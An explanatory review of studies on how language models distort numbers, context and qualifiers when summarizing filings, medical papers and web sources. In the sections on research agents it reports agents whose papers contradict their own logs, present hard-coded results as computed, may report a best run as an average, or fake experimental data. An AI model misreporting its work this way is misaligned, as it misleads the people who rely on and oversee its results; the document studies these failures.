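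Two small language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, each read a document and gave probabilities that the outlook for the company was bearish, neutral or bullish. They then did the same for a summary about 4% as long. Lee and colleagues counted a flip whenever the most likely label changed. With plain summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, the label flipped for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Some flips would have happened anyway, because the models are not perfectly consistent. But when they reread the original, the label changed for only 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls, so most of the flips were due to the summaries.

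Lee and colleagues split the filings into single facts and sorted them into headline results, boilerplate, and context that helps a reader interpret the results. For example, "revenue grew 12%" would be a headline result, and "nine points of the growth came from an acquisition" would be context. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries.

To test whether the missing context mattered, the researchers added it back to the summaries that had caused flips. For filings, this restored the original label in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts, so about a fifth of the flips seem to be due to missing context. For earnings calls, where the summaries had kept more context, the figures were 33% with the missing context and 19% to 27% with the other facts. Longer summaries helped less than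 one might expect. Even with 40 bullet points, flips stayed well above the rate for rereading.

None of these flips has to involve a wrong number, and some may not be mistakes. Lee and colleagues also tested their summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share prices. Forecasts based on their best summaries had a correlation with later returns 8.3% higher than forecasts based on the full documents, so the full documents must sometimes lead to the wrong decision. Plain summaries made the forecasts worse, as the reported figures imply a correlation about 12.5% lower than with the full documents. The flip rate is best read as a measure of how much a summary changes the message. No analysts took part, so it is unknown how often a summary would change a human analyst's mind.

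### What the studies' own remedies changed

Lee and colleagues got the largest improvement by instructing GPT-5.4-mini to keep, for each important point, the comparison, caveat or offsetting fact needed to interpret it. The summaries did not get longer, and flips fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings. Flips also fell from 24.9% to 22.1% for earnings calls, but that drop could be due to chance.

In Lee and colleagues' more elaborate method, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each write a summary under the new instructions. An AI agent then looks for claims or omissions on which the two summaries differ, searches the source for the relevant terms, and reads a short passage around each match. It scores both summaries on how much they overclaim and how well they cover the source, then picks one and leaves its text unchanged. In early trials the agent could edit the summaries, but its edits tended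 to remove context and make the results worse.

This method reduced flips to 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls. For filings, the better instructions accounted for 10.3 points of the 12-point drop, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The checking seemed to help with earnings calls, where the agent's choice produced 3.7 points fewer flips than a random choice between the same two summaries.

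A method like this can catch a wrong number only when the summaries disagree. If one summary gives 12% and the other gives 21%, the agent checks the source, but if both give the same wrong figure, nothing prompts it to check. The method will therefore work best when models make different mistakes, and it's not clear how often they make the same mistake with a number.

Liu and colleagues tried two ways to make the summaries more faithful. In one, each model listed the three to five most important claims in the source, with the evidence for them, before writing. In the other, it checked its own draft against the source and revised it. Raters preferred the human summary for faithfulness 68% of the time with the ordinary prompt, 65% with the list of claims and 64% with the revision. On 120 documents, differences this small could well be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the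 models dropped low-confidence content when revising, so the revised summaries may have become more faithful partly by saying less.

For each trial, Williams used software to retrieve ten abstracts from a collection of 13,746 published papers linked to the trials, and placed them in the prompt ahead of the record. Williams instructed the models to treat the abstracts as background and still take their claims only from the record. The share of sentences that an automatic entailment checker classified as supported was 1.3 percentage points higher in the new summaries than in the old, or about one extra sentence in every 77. This gain is tiny, but it is statistically significant because there were 1,800 pairs of summaries.

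It also provides almost no evidence about numbers, because nobody scored the new summaries by hand. On the 51 summaries that the annotator did score, the checker's ratings correlated weakly with the overall human score (0.30) and essentially not at all with the score for unsupported claims (−0.06). The cause is more likely the checker itself, a small model called DeBERTa-v3-small, than entailment as a method. Williams argues that entailment can't detect a plausible claim that doesn't contradict the source, but that seems wrong, because a source doesn't entail a claim that it never makes, and a good checker should give such a claim a low score.

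The extra abstracts might even cause new errors in the numbers. A published paper can report a later follow-up or a different subgroup than the registry record does, and the model could confuse these similar figures with the right ones.

### What the rates can be compared on

Comparisons within one study are reasonably fair, because every model had the same documents, instructions and judge. For example, GPT-5 had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on Vectara's articles, and better instructions reduced flips in company filings. Most comparisons between studies aren't fair, because each study counts different things.

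| Study | What it counts | Who judges | What can count as a fault with every number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, factual accuracy | Points per summary | One annotator | Very little, since the dimension covers numerical results |
| Liu and colleagues, source-only test | Claims | GPT-5.4 | Any other claim without support |
| Vectara | Summaries | Vectara's detector | Any other content without support |
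| EBU and BBC | Answers | Journalists | Poor sourcing, among other things |
| Lee and colleagues | Changed conclusions | Two small language models | Missing context |

The unit alone can change a rate enormously. Williams cites a study of medical summaries by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. That sounds far better than faults in a third of summaries. But if a share $p$ of sentences contain an error and the errors are independent, the share of summaries of $n$ sentences with at least one error is

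$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1.47% of sentences contain an error and the errors are independent, about 26% of 20-sentence summaries will contain at least one ($1-0.9853^{20} \approx 26\%$). The same performance could therefore be reported as an error rate of 1.5% or 26%. The second figure would be lower if the errors cluster in a few summaries.

The most useful measure of numerical accuracy would be the share of figures in a summary that are wrong, but none of these studies reports it. It would need to be paired with a measure of how many of the source's important numbers the summary kept. Otherwise, a model that restates two figures correctly and drops ten would score better than one that restates twelve and gets one wrong.

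Most of the comparisons also lack human scores. Liu and colleagues scored human and model summaries of the same documents with the same checker, so they could tell that a score of 78 was only about 6 points below what people achieve. Williams had no summaries by medical writers to compare with the models' 2.29 for factual accuracy, so nobody knows whether a professional working from the same trial records would have scored higher.

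## Are wrong numbers invented, or taken from the wrong place?

A number that the source doesn't support as stated is either missing from the source or misattributed, meaning it is in the source but belongs to something else. In the only study that seems to have counted the two separately, about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed. That study covers research papers written by AI agents, which mostly restate results from the agents' own files. The proportion may differ in reports compiled from web pages.

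### Papers by research agents

A research agent is a language model that can write and run code and keep working on a task for hours without help. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on 15 open research problems from ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. Each problem was an unpublished follow-up to one of the scientist's own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran its own experiments and wrote a new paper. Its instructions required every number in the new paper to trace back to an entry in its logs.

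Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. Four ran on Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), two on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and three on the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. An LLM judge, also running on GPT-6 Astra, read each paper alongside the agent's files and checked whether the work was honest, complete and up to the standard the scientist had set. Only 21 papers passed the honesty check (the integrity gate): 11 by GPT-6 Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. No paper passed all three checks.

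A paper had to pass every item in the integrity gate, so one misreported detail was enough to fail it, and failing did not necessarily mean fraud. Some papers reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten runs where there had been nine. The judge found 85 papers with numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, but only 2 with results that were typed into the code and presented as computed. It found contradicted numbers in 14 of the 15 papers by Claude Opus 5 and in none of those by GPT-6 Astra.

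The pass rate also depends on the judge. A second judge running on Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers and passed 12, whereas the original judge had passed 6 of the same 30.

### Sorting 256 numbers

A verdict on a whole paper doesn't show where its wrong numbers came from. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) therefore compared individual numbers from 18 of the papers with the agents' files, which the benchmark's creators had released in full. They included only numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits, because shorter numbers match too many unrelated things. One of the 18 papers had no extractable numbers.

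For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches in the files, could open other files, and then chose one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files contain this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
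| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a chosen threshold, or an extraction error | 45 |

That leaves 211 reported results, of which 53 were unsupported. Of those 53, 47 (89%) were in the files but belonged to something else. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that the team's automatic checker had already confirmed, so the raw counts don't represent the papers as a whole. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore weighted each labelled number by how many numbers in its paper it stood for. If a paper had 90 unconfirmed numbers and the annotator labelled nine of them, each would count as ten. After weighting, 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

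The weighted results also allow an estimate of the share of figures that are wrong, which the studies of summaries did not report. Roughly a quarter to a third of the numerical results in these papers seem to have been unsupported, which is a lot for systems restating their own records. The rate for the strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, could be much lower, since the second batch was meant to include a paper from each agent but ended up without one of its papers.

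### What the misattributed numbers were

The misattributed numbers fell into recurring patterns. The table gives one example of each, slightly simplified.

| Pattern | What the agent's paper stated | Where the value occurs in its files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453, from a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline method, 0.99920 |
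| One run given as an average | A mean error over three runs | The error in a single run |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control that used raw inputs | An error of 0.1437 for a version with a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 for the extra quantum operations needed | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting given as a result | A result of 0.1000 | A training setting |

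In the first example, the method's typical error could be much larger or smaller than 0.045, because a standard deviation shows only the spread.

The fidelity example shows how a misattributed number can undermine an experiment. Fidelity measures how close a quantum state is to the intended one, with 1 being perfect. The example probably comes from a benchmark problem in which agents had to adapt an algorithm to quantum chips on which only neighbouring qubits interact, and measure the resulting loss of accuracy. The baseline ran without the restriction, so crediting its 0.9992 to the new method would hide the loss that the experiment was supposed to measure.

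An agent that reports one run's result as an average could have made a mistake, or it could have picked the best of three runs. The labels don't distinguish between these cases or record intent.

Models make similar mistakes when the source is someone else's paper. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a much older model, to collect measurements of crystals from published papers. In one run that they checked against values people had read by hand, nearly half of the wrong entries were correct numbers recorded in the wrong place, such as under the wrong label or measurement condition. They confirmed no case of an invented value across the whole project. Some errors came from converting the PDFs to text, so the results don't measure GPT-4o's accuracy alone.

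### Did the numbers really come from the files?

Finding a value in the files doesn't prove that the agent took it from there. An agent looking for a multiplier is unlikely to take it from a timer. It may have invented the 1.57, and the files contain so many numbers that one was likely to match by chance.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often such coincidences happen. They deliberately made reported numbers wrong by shifting each one by seven units in the last digit, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. Even when the search skipped large blocks of raw data, it found 72% of the altered numbers somewhere in the files.

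If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 38 would therefore have turned up by chance. In the same search, 48 did. (This differs slightly from the 47 labelled "wrong source" because the annotators judged the context as well as the value.) The five missing numbers allow a rough estimate of how many were invented. If 28% of invented numbers match nothing, then

$$\text{invented numbers} \approx \frac{5}{0.28} \approx 18$$

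which is about a third of the 53. The estimate rests on only five numbers, and it is too high if some of those five were real results that the agent never saved. Misattribution still looks like the larger problem, but its share could be nearer two-thirds than four-fifths.

A number labelled "not found" wasn't necessarily invented either. Of the six numbers with this label, some were quoted from earlier literature, some looked like the results of calculations that the agent did while writing and never saved, and some had no visible origin. A calculated figure can be faithful without appearing in any file. For example, if the files give errors of 0.045 and 0.026 for two methods, the paper can fairly report that the error fell by 42%.

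The labels seem fairly reliable, although both annotators were authors of the study. Neither saw the checker's verdicts, and they agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled. Four of those agreements came after the first annotator corrected labels that broke the written rules, but the second annotator had already chosen the corrected label each time. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the old labels, 15 labels stayed the same and the other five moved towards "wrong source", so the original labels, if anything, undercount misattribution.

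The small sample is a bigger limitation. Fifty-three unsupported numbers from fewer than 18 papers carry less information than 53 independent cases, because an agent that misreads its own results file once can get a whole table wrong. The papers also all come from one benchmark in the computational sciences.

Other agents may invent more. *YouRA* (2026) compares three research systems running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5. Two automatic analysers agreed that 27 of one system's 30 papers used real data, but only 17 and 11 of the 30 papers by each of the other two did. Simulated data can be legitimate if the paper says it is simulated, but human reviewers confirmed 64 of a sample of 85 automatic flags for faked experimental results.

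### Reports compiled from web pages

No published study seems to have separated invented numbers from misattributed ones among the numerical errors in web-based reports. The closest evidence is about whole sentences and their citations.

A deep research system searches the web and writes a long report with citations, usually by splitting the work among several agents. Searchers extract or summarize web pages, researchers turn that material into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report, so a figure can be restated several times along the way. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems on 20 questions. They started from sentences in the final reports that the citations did not support and worked backwards, using GPT-5 mini to compare what each agent wrote with what it had received.

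An error counted as a hallucination if the agent's input did not fully support the sentence, and as a citation mistake if the input did support it but the agent left out a citation or relied on uncited material.

| System | Models | Claims supported by their citations | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2, Nemotron Nano 30B | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
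| MS-Agent | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In most of the errors from AI-Q and MS-Agent, the agent had the information but cited it badly. But in TrajectoryKit, which runs entirely on a small model, the orchestrator repeatedly made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real web page that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the difference has more to do with the models than with how the systems divide the work, though they didn't test this by swapping the models.

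The tracing probably attributes too large a share of errors to the orchestrator, because it works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. In a separate test on sampled sentences, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences and its orchestrator in 30.9%. MS-Agent's summaries of single web pages had mistakes in only 0.9%. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences mean little.

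None of these percentages measures errors in numbers, and the study left out tables, where many of a report's figures are likely to be. The categories also don't match the ones used for the agents' papers. A standard deviation restated as a mean would count as a hallucination here, even though the number came from the input, because the input doesn't support the sentence. A correct figure without a citation would count as an error.

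The individual cases include another kind of misattribution, in which a number comes from one document but the citation points to another. One AI-Q report stated that, according to an OECD survey, infrastructure made up roughly 6–7% of large public pension investors' assets. The researcher agent had read those figures in other documents but cited only the OECD report, which does not support them. The orchestrator then copied the figures and the citation into the final report.

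Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measured how often unsupported claims came from wrong citations rather than invention. They tested six systems, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, on 100 questions chosen to provoke errors. Between 22% and 32% of claims were not supported by their citations. In a third to two-thirds of those cases, depending on the system, the system had retrieved a page that supported the claim but cited a different one. In the rest, nothing it had retrieved supported the claim.

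This split is more even than the one in the research agents' papers, but the two aren't directly comparable. Zhan and colleagues counted all claims, not only numbers, and their "fabrication" category would usually include a number attached to the wrong quantity. Their results suggest that web-based reports contain a good deal of both invention and misattribution, but don't give a split for numbers alone.

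Deep research systems do invent some things. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) estimated in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten older models and agents had probably never existed. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of it. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may have been real.

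### Why readers miss misattributed numbers

A reader can expose many invented numbers by searching the source for them, but a misattributed number does appear in the source, so neither a manual nor an automatic search will catch it. To catch it, the reader has to compare the sentence with the row, the column heading and the definition of the quantity. Most readers of a research agent's paper can't do this because they never see the underlying files.

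A misattributed number also tends to look right if it comes from a neighbouring entry, because it usually has the right units, size and number of decimal places. *ProReviewer* (2026) includes an example from an AI system that reviews scientific papers. In its notes, the system listed 0.5251 as the result for one setting, but that value came from another row of the same table, and the correct one was 0.5336. Both are well below the rival method's 0.7023, so the error didn't change the conclusion and a reader had no reason to check. Numbers from unrelated places can be easier to spot. In the crystal data, a supposed measurement of 110 was the label of a crystal direction, and it was far larger than the values for similar materials.

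Expertise may help less than one would hope in spotting errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in deep research reports on their own subjects. The claims included hidden test items with known answers, and four-fifths of these items contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test items correctly, although their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Someone who rejected every test item would have scored about 80%. The planted errors included misattributed citations and wrongly combined facts, but Huang and colleagues didn't report a separate score for numbers.

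The only direct comparison between the two kinds of wrong number used a model as the reader. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same passages, closest matches and labelling guide that the annotators had used. It accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers as traceable and none of the six that were not found. With only six numbers in the second group, the difference could be due to chance.

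## Do models keep "some", "most" and "in this study"?

Models often drop these qualifiers, at least when summarizing medical papers. In the largest test, three widely used models from early 2025 stated cautiously worded results more broadly in 36% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did this much less often. A broadened summary may contain no wrong number, because the model has dropped the number or the words that limited it. For example, shortening the result of the invented blood-pressure trial to "drug A lowers blood pressure" would omit the 38.3%, the 12 weeks and the 240 adults.

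### What the largest test counted

For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Half of the abstracts came from leading medical journals such as the *Lancet*, and half from journals that cover many sciences, such as *Nature*. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2). The other six, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

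The coders looked for three ways in which a summary can widen a result.

| Shift | What the abstract reported | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| To a generic | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, more had blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3) |
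| To the present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| To advice | The results support using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for heart patients (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

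Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text as having a broad conclusion if it stated any of its results in one of these ways. They did not judge whether the broad version was true. They measured how often limits disappeared, and did not count swaps between quantifiers, such as "some" becoming "most".

These shifts vary a lot in seriousness. The coffee sentence changes little except the tense. LLaMA 3.3 made a much worse change to an abstract about the drug dulaglutide. The abstract reported that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, which leaves out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the finding of no effect, and adds a claim about safety.

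Whether a text counted as broad seems to have depended on its tense. The paper breaks down the changes only for the four older models, and in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that went from narrow to broad equaled the number that went from past to present tense. This makes sense because generics are in the present tense by definition, and advice usually is too. Lost quantifiers were also common (51 of GPT-4 Turbo's 200 summaries contained a generic where the abstract had none), but a change of tense was enough on its own to make a summary count as broad.

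### Which models broadened the results

The study's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized "in 26–73% of cases". It comes from the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. With a plain request, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries had a broad conclusion, 26 more than the abstracts. With a request for accuracy, 93 of LLaMA 3.3's did, 73 more than the abstracts. Only the 80 abstracts with narrow conclusions could be given broader ones, so counting how many of those 80 were is more informative.

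| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Claude models stayed closest to their sources overall. Claude 2 wrote broad conclusions in 105 of its 200 summaries, compared with 108 of the abstracts. Although these totals are close, 23 summaries differed from their abstracts, with 10 broader and 13 narrower.

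Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a less clear success. Peters and Chin-Yee place it with the models that did not differ significantly from the abstracts, and ChatGPT-4.5 with the six that did. But Claude had 40 broad summaries (p = 0.064) and ChatGPT-4.5 had 41 (p = 0.047), both about twice the 20 in the abstracts. Neither p-value is below the 0.025 threshold in the paper's methods section. GPT-3.5 Turbo also fell just short of a significant difference.

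Most models broadened conclusions more often when asked for accuracy. A prompt telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, broadening 8 abstracts instead of 14. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they didn't test this. They also tried only one wording, so other requests for accuracy might work better. Telling models to "take a deep breath" and work step by step had no significant effect overall, although it helped LLaMA 3.3 and made DeepSeek much worse.

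Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, based on 400 summaries at the lower setting. Many chat websites don't let users change the temperature.

Newer models did worse on average, but not in every case. With the plain request, the number of medical abstracts given a broad summary rose from 51 for LLaMA 2 to 89 for LLaMA 3.3, and from 19 for Claude 2 to 31 and then 40 for its successors. The count was 50 for GPT-4 Turbo, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. The older models were tested through a programming interface and most of the newer ones through chat websites, whose hidden instructions and settings may explain some of the increase.

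The subject of the papers may matter more than the age of the model. Only 20 of the medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, but 88 of the 100 from the general science journals did. With the plain request, the four older models wrote between 83 and 91 broad summaries of those 100, so the total hardly changed, though it had little room to rise. The newer models summarized only medical abstracts. Perhaps models describe medical results in the style that other sciences already use. That would be a narrower finding than "chatbots exaggerate science", though such summaries would still be unfaithful to a medical paper whose authors had chosen their words carefully.

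### What does an odds ratio of 4.85 mean?

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts, who had summarized the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The 600 model summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo (400 of them, mostly through ChatGPT), ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the model summaries as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

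The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of chances only when both chances are small. Suppose an expert's summary of an article has a 20% chance of containing a broad conclusion, which is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A model's odds would be 4.85 times as high, about 1.21, which is a chance of 55% (43% to 66% across the confidence interval). The model would then be 2.7 times as likely as the expert to write a broad conclusion. If the expert's chance were 50%, the model's would be 83%, which is 1.7 times as high.

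The paper and its publicity both blur the difference between odds and probability. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* says that chatbots were nearly five times as likely as people to produce broad generalizations. The paper says that model summaries of abstracts were "twice as likely" as the abstracts to contain broad conclusions. That can't be literally true, because 54% of the abstracts had one and twice that is 108%. Doubling the odds would raise 54% to about 70%. The paper also says that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely to have a broad conclusion, but between 76 and 93 of its 100 summaries had one, compared with 20 of the abstracts, which is about four or five times as many.

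The pooled figure also combines models with very different results. Compared with the experts' summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through the API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. This comparison did not include any Claude models, the family that did best on abstracts.

### Is a generic in a summary an error?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts that models loosen the wording of abstracts but doubts that this amounts to distortion. Abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write, while in discussion sections the same scientists interpret their results and often go well beyond them. Grawitch argues that readers want a summary to explain what a study means, so summarizing involves some broadening. The study Grawitch discusses cannot distinguish a reasonable inference from an exaggeration.

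He is right about that last point, and Peters and Chin-Yee themselves say that broad statements can be justified and useful. They reply that someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the text claims. This seems right for a medical paper. A doctor who reads "dulaglutide is safe" in a summary can't tell whether the trial's authors said so or the model added it.

The results for full articles answer part of the objection about abstracts, because full articles include the discussion sections that Grawitch has in mind. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were still 6.72 times as high for the models' summaries as for the articles. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, so it is possible to write a useful summary for doctors without broadening the results.

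It is less clear whether the human comparison was fair. Specialists write *Journal Watch* for other doctors, while the models had no instructions about their role or audience. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, which have reasons to hype research, may overgeneralize more. A comparison with press releases would probably give a smaller odds ratio, and a model told to write for doctors might have done better.

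Generics also have no fixed meaning, which makes it hard to call them errors. Clelland and Haigh (2025) point out in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that a generic about women can be true despite many exceptions, whereas a single exception disproves a statement about all women. "Drug A lowers blood pressure" could therefore be true even if many patients don't respond. Whether the trial's results entail it depends on how much the reader takes it to claim.

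### How far do readers think a generic applies?

Clelland and Haigh compared headlines about health research. Readers thought that generic headlines applied slightly more widely than ones with "some", but no more widely than headlines in the past tense. This suggests that changing "reduced" to "reduces" in a summary may make little difference to ordinary readers, while dropping "some" may matter a bit more.

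In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and wrote three versions of each: one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge. Participants rated how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from 1 ("only to the people studied") to 5 ("all people"). The researchers collected 50 sets of answers from each model.

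Across all groups, ratings of how widely a claim applied were 0.36 points higher for generics than for the same claims in the past tense. The table compares each group's ratings of the generics with those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely the generic applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
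| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Specialists gave the narrowest interpretations, laypeople gave broader ones, and the models gave the broadest. When a claim changed from the generic form to the past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings by about half a point more than laypeople did. Peters and colleagues conclude that writing in the past tense may not reliably stop the public from overgeneralizing. This weakens the case for one of the 2025 study's remedies, that developers make chatbots report results in the past tense. That study's measure depended heavily on tense, so the change could greatly improve a model's score while doing little for lay readers.

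The models' high ratings may not be mistakes. DeepSeek often justified its answers by pointing to other research, and there is plenty of it on statins. The ratings also combine how much a sentence seems to claim with whether the claim is believable, and nobody recorded which findings the human participants already knew.

Peters and colleagues suggest that models may write so many generics because they rate them too highly, but their own results offer mixed support. When asked which wording would best report a significant finding with a medium effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 26 of 50 answers. DeepSeek chose it in only 2, although it had rated generics as applying more widely than ChatGPT-5 had.

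Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% preferred the bare generic. But the 2025 study counted sentences of the "suggests" kind as overgeneralizations. The full version of its coffee example begins "The results suggest that", followed by a claim in the present tense. Some of what that study counted against the models was therefore wording that most scientists would recommend. (The opposite problem, in which a model removes "may" or "suggests", is a matter of stated uncertainty.)

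### All, most or some?

A generic is a general statement with no quantifier, so the reader has to supply one. People say "insects have six legs", which is true of almost all insects, but also "mosquitoes carry malaria", which is true of fewer than 1% of mosquitoes. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) worked out which quantifier language models implicitly supply.

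They didn't ask the models, because answers can depend on small details of the prompt. Instead they measured how well a model predicts the end of a sentence after different quantifiers. Take "tigers have stripes". The model reads "all tigers have", "most tigers have" and "some tigers have", and each time gives a probability that the next word is "stripes". The quantifier that makes "stripes" most probable is the best fit. For longer endings, the method averages over the words or pieces of words $t_i$ in the set $P$ that states the property:

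$$H = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $t_{<i}$ is everything before the piece $t_i$, including the quantifier. $H$ is called the surprisal, and the quantifier with the lowest $H$ wins.

The researchers applied this to 970 generics from web pages and Reddit, using three Mistral models that are now old. "All" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of the sentences, and "some" was the best fit for about 18%. "Omnivores eat both plants and animals" matched "all", "People adapt to total blindness" matched "most", and "Plastics bind heavy metals" matched "some". As a check, they removed the quantifier from sentences that had one, and the method usually recovered it.

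Adding the text that came before a generic barely changed these proportions. The content of the sentence had more effect. Negative stereotypes about a group of people mostly went with "all" and positive ones with "most". Negative claims mostly went with "all" even when the group was invented.

The method shows which word makes a sentence most predictable, which may not be the word a model would use when restating it. Still, it suggests how errors could build up when a model restates another model's summary, as research agents often do. If 38.3% of adults responded to drug A, one summary might say "adults respond to drug A", and the next might change that to "most adults respond", which is false. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues did not test rewriting, so it's unknown how often this happens.

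### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the 2025 study on models released in 2026. Grawitch tried its three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they did not reliably make the same kinds of generalization. He used only one article, the study itself, and calls the result anecdotal. That article might also be an unusually easy test, since it is about overgeneralizing.

Language models do still seem to use generics often in other kinds of writing. In *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts*, Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found more generics in argumentative essays by language models than in essays by people.

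The closest evidence on current models comes from research agents. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures how often an agent's main conclusions are firmer or broader than its cited documents support. For each conclusion, one AI agent searches the cited documents for support and another searches for limits and counterevidence. An LLM judge then scores the conclusion against everything they found, from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially overstated.

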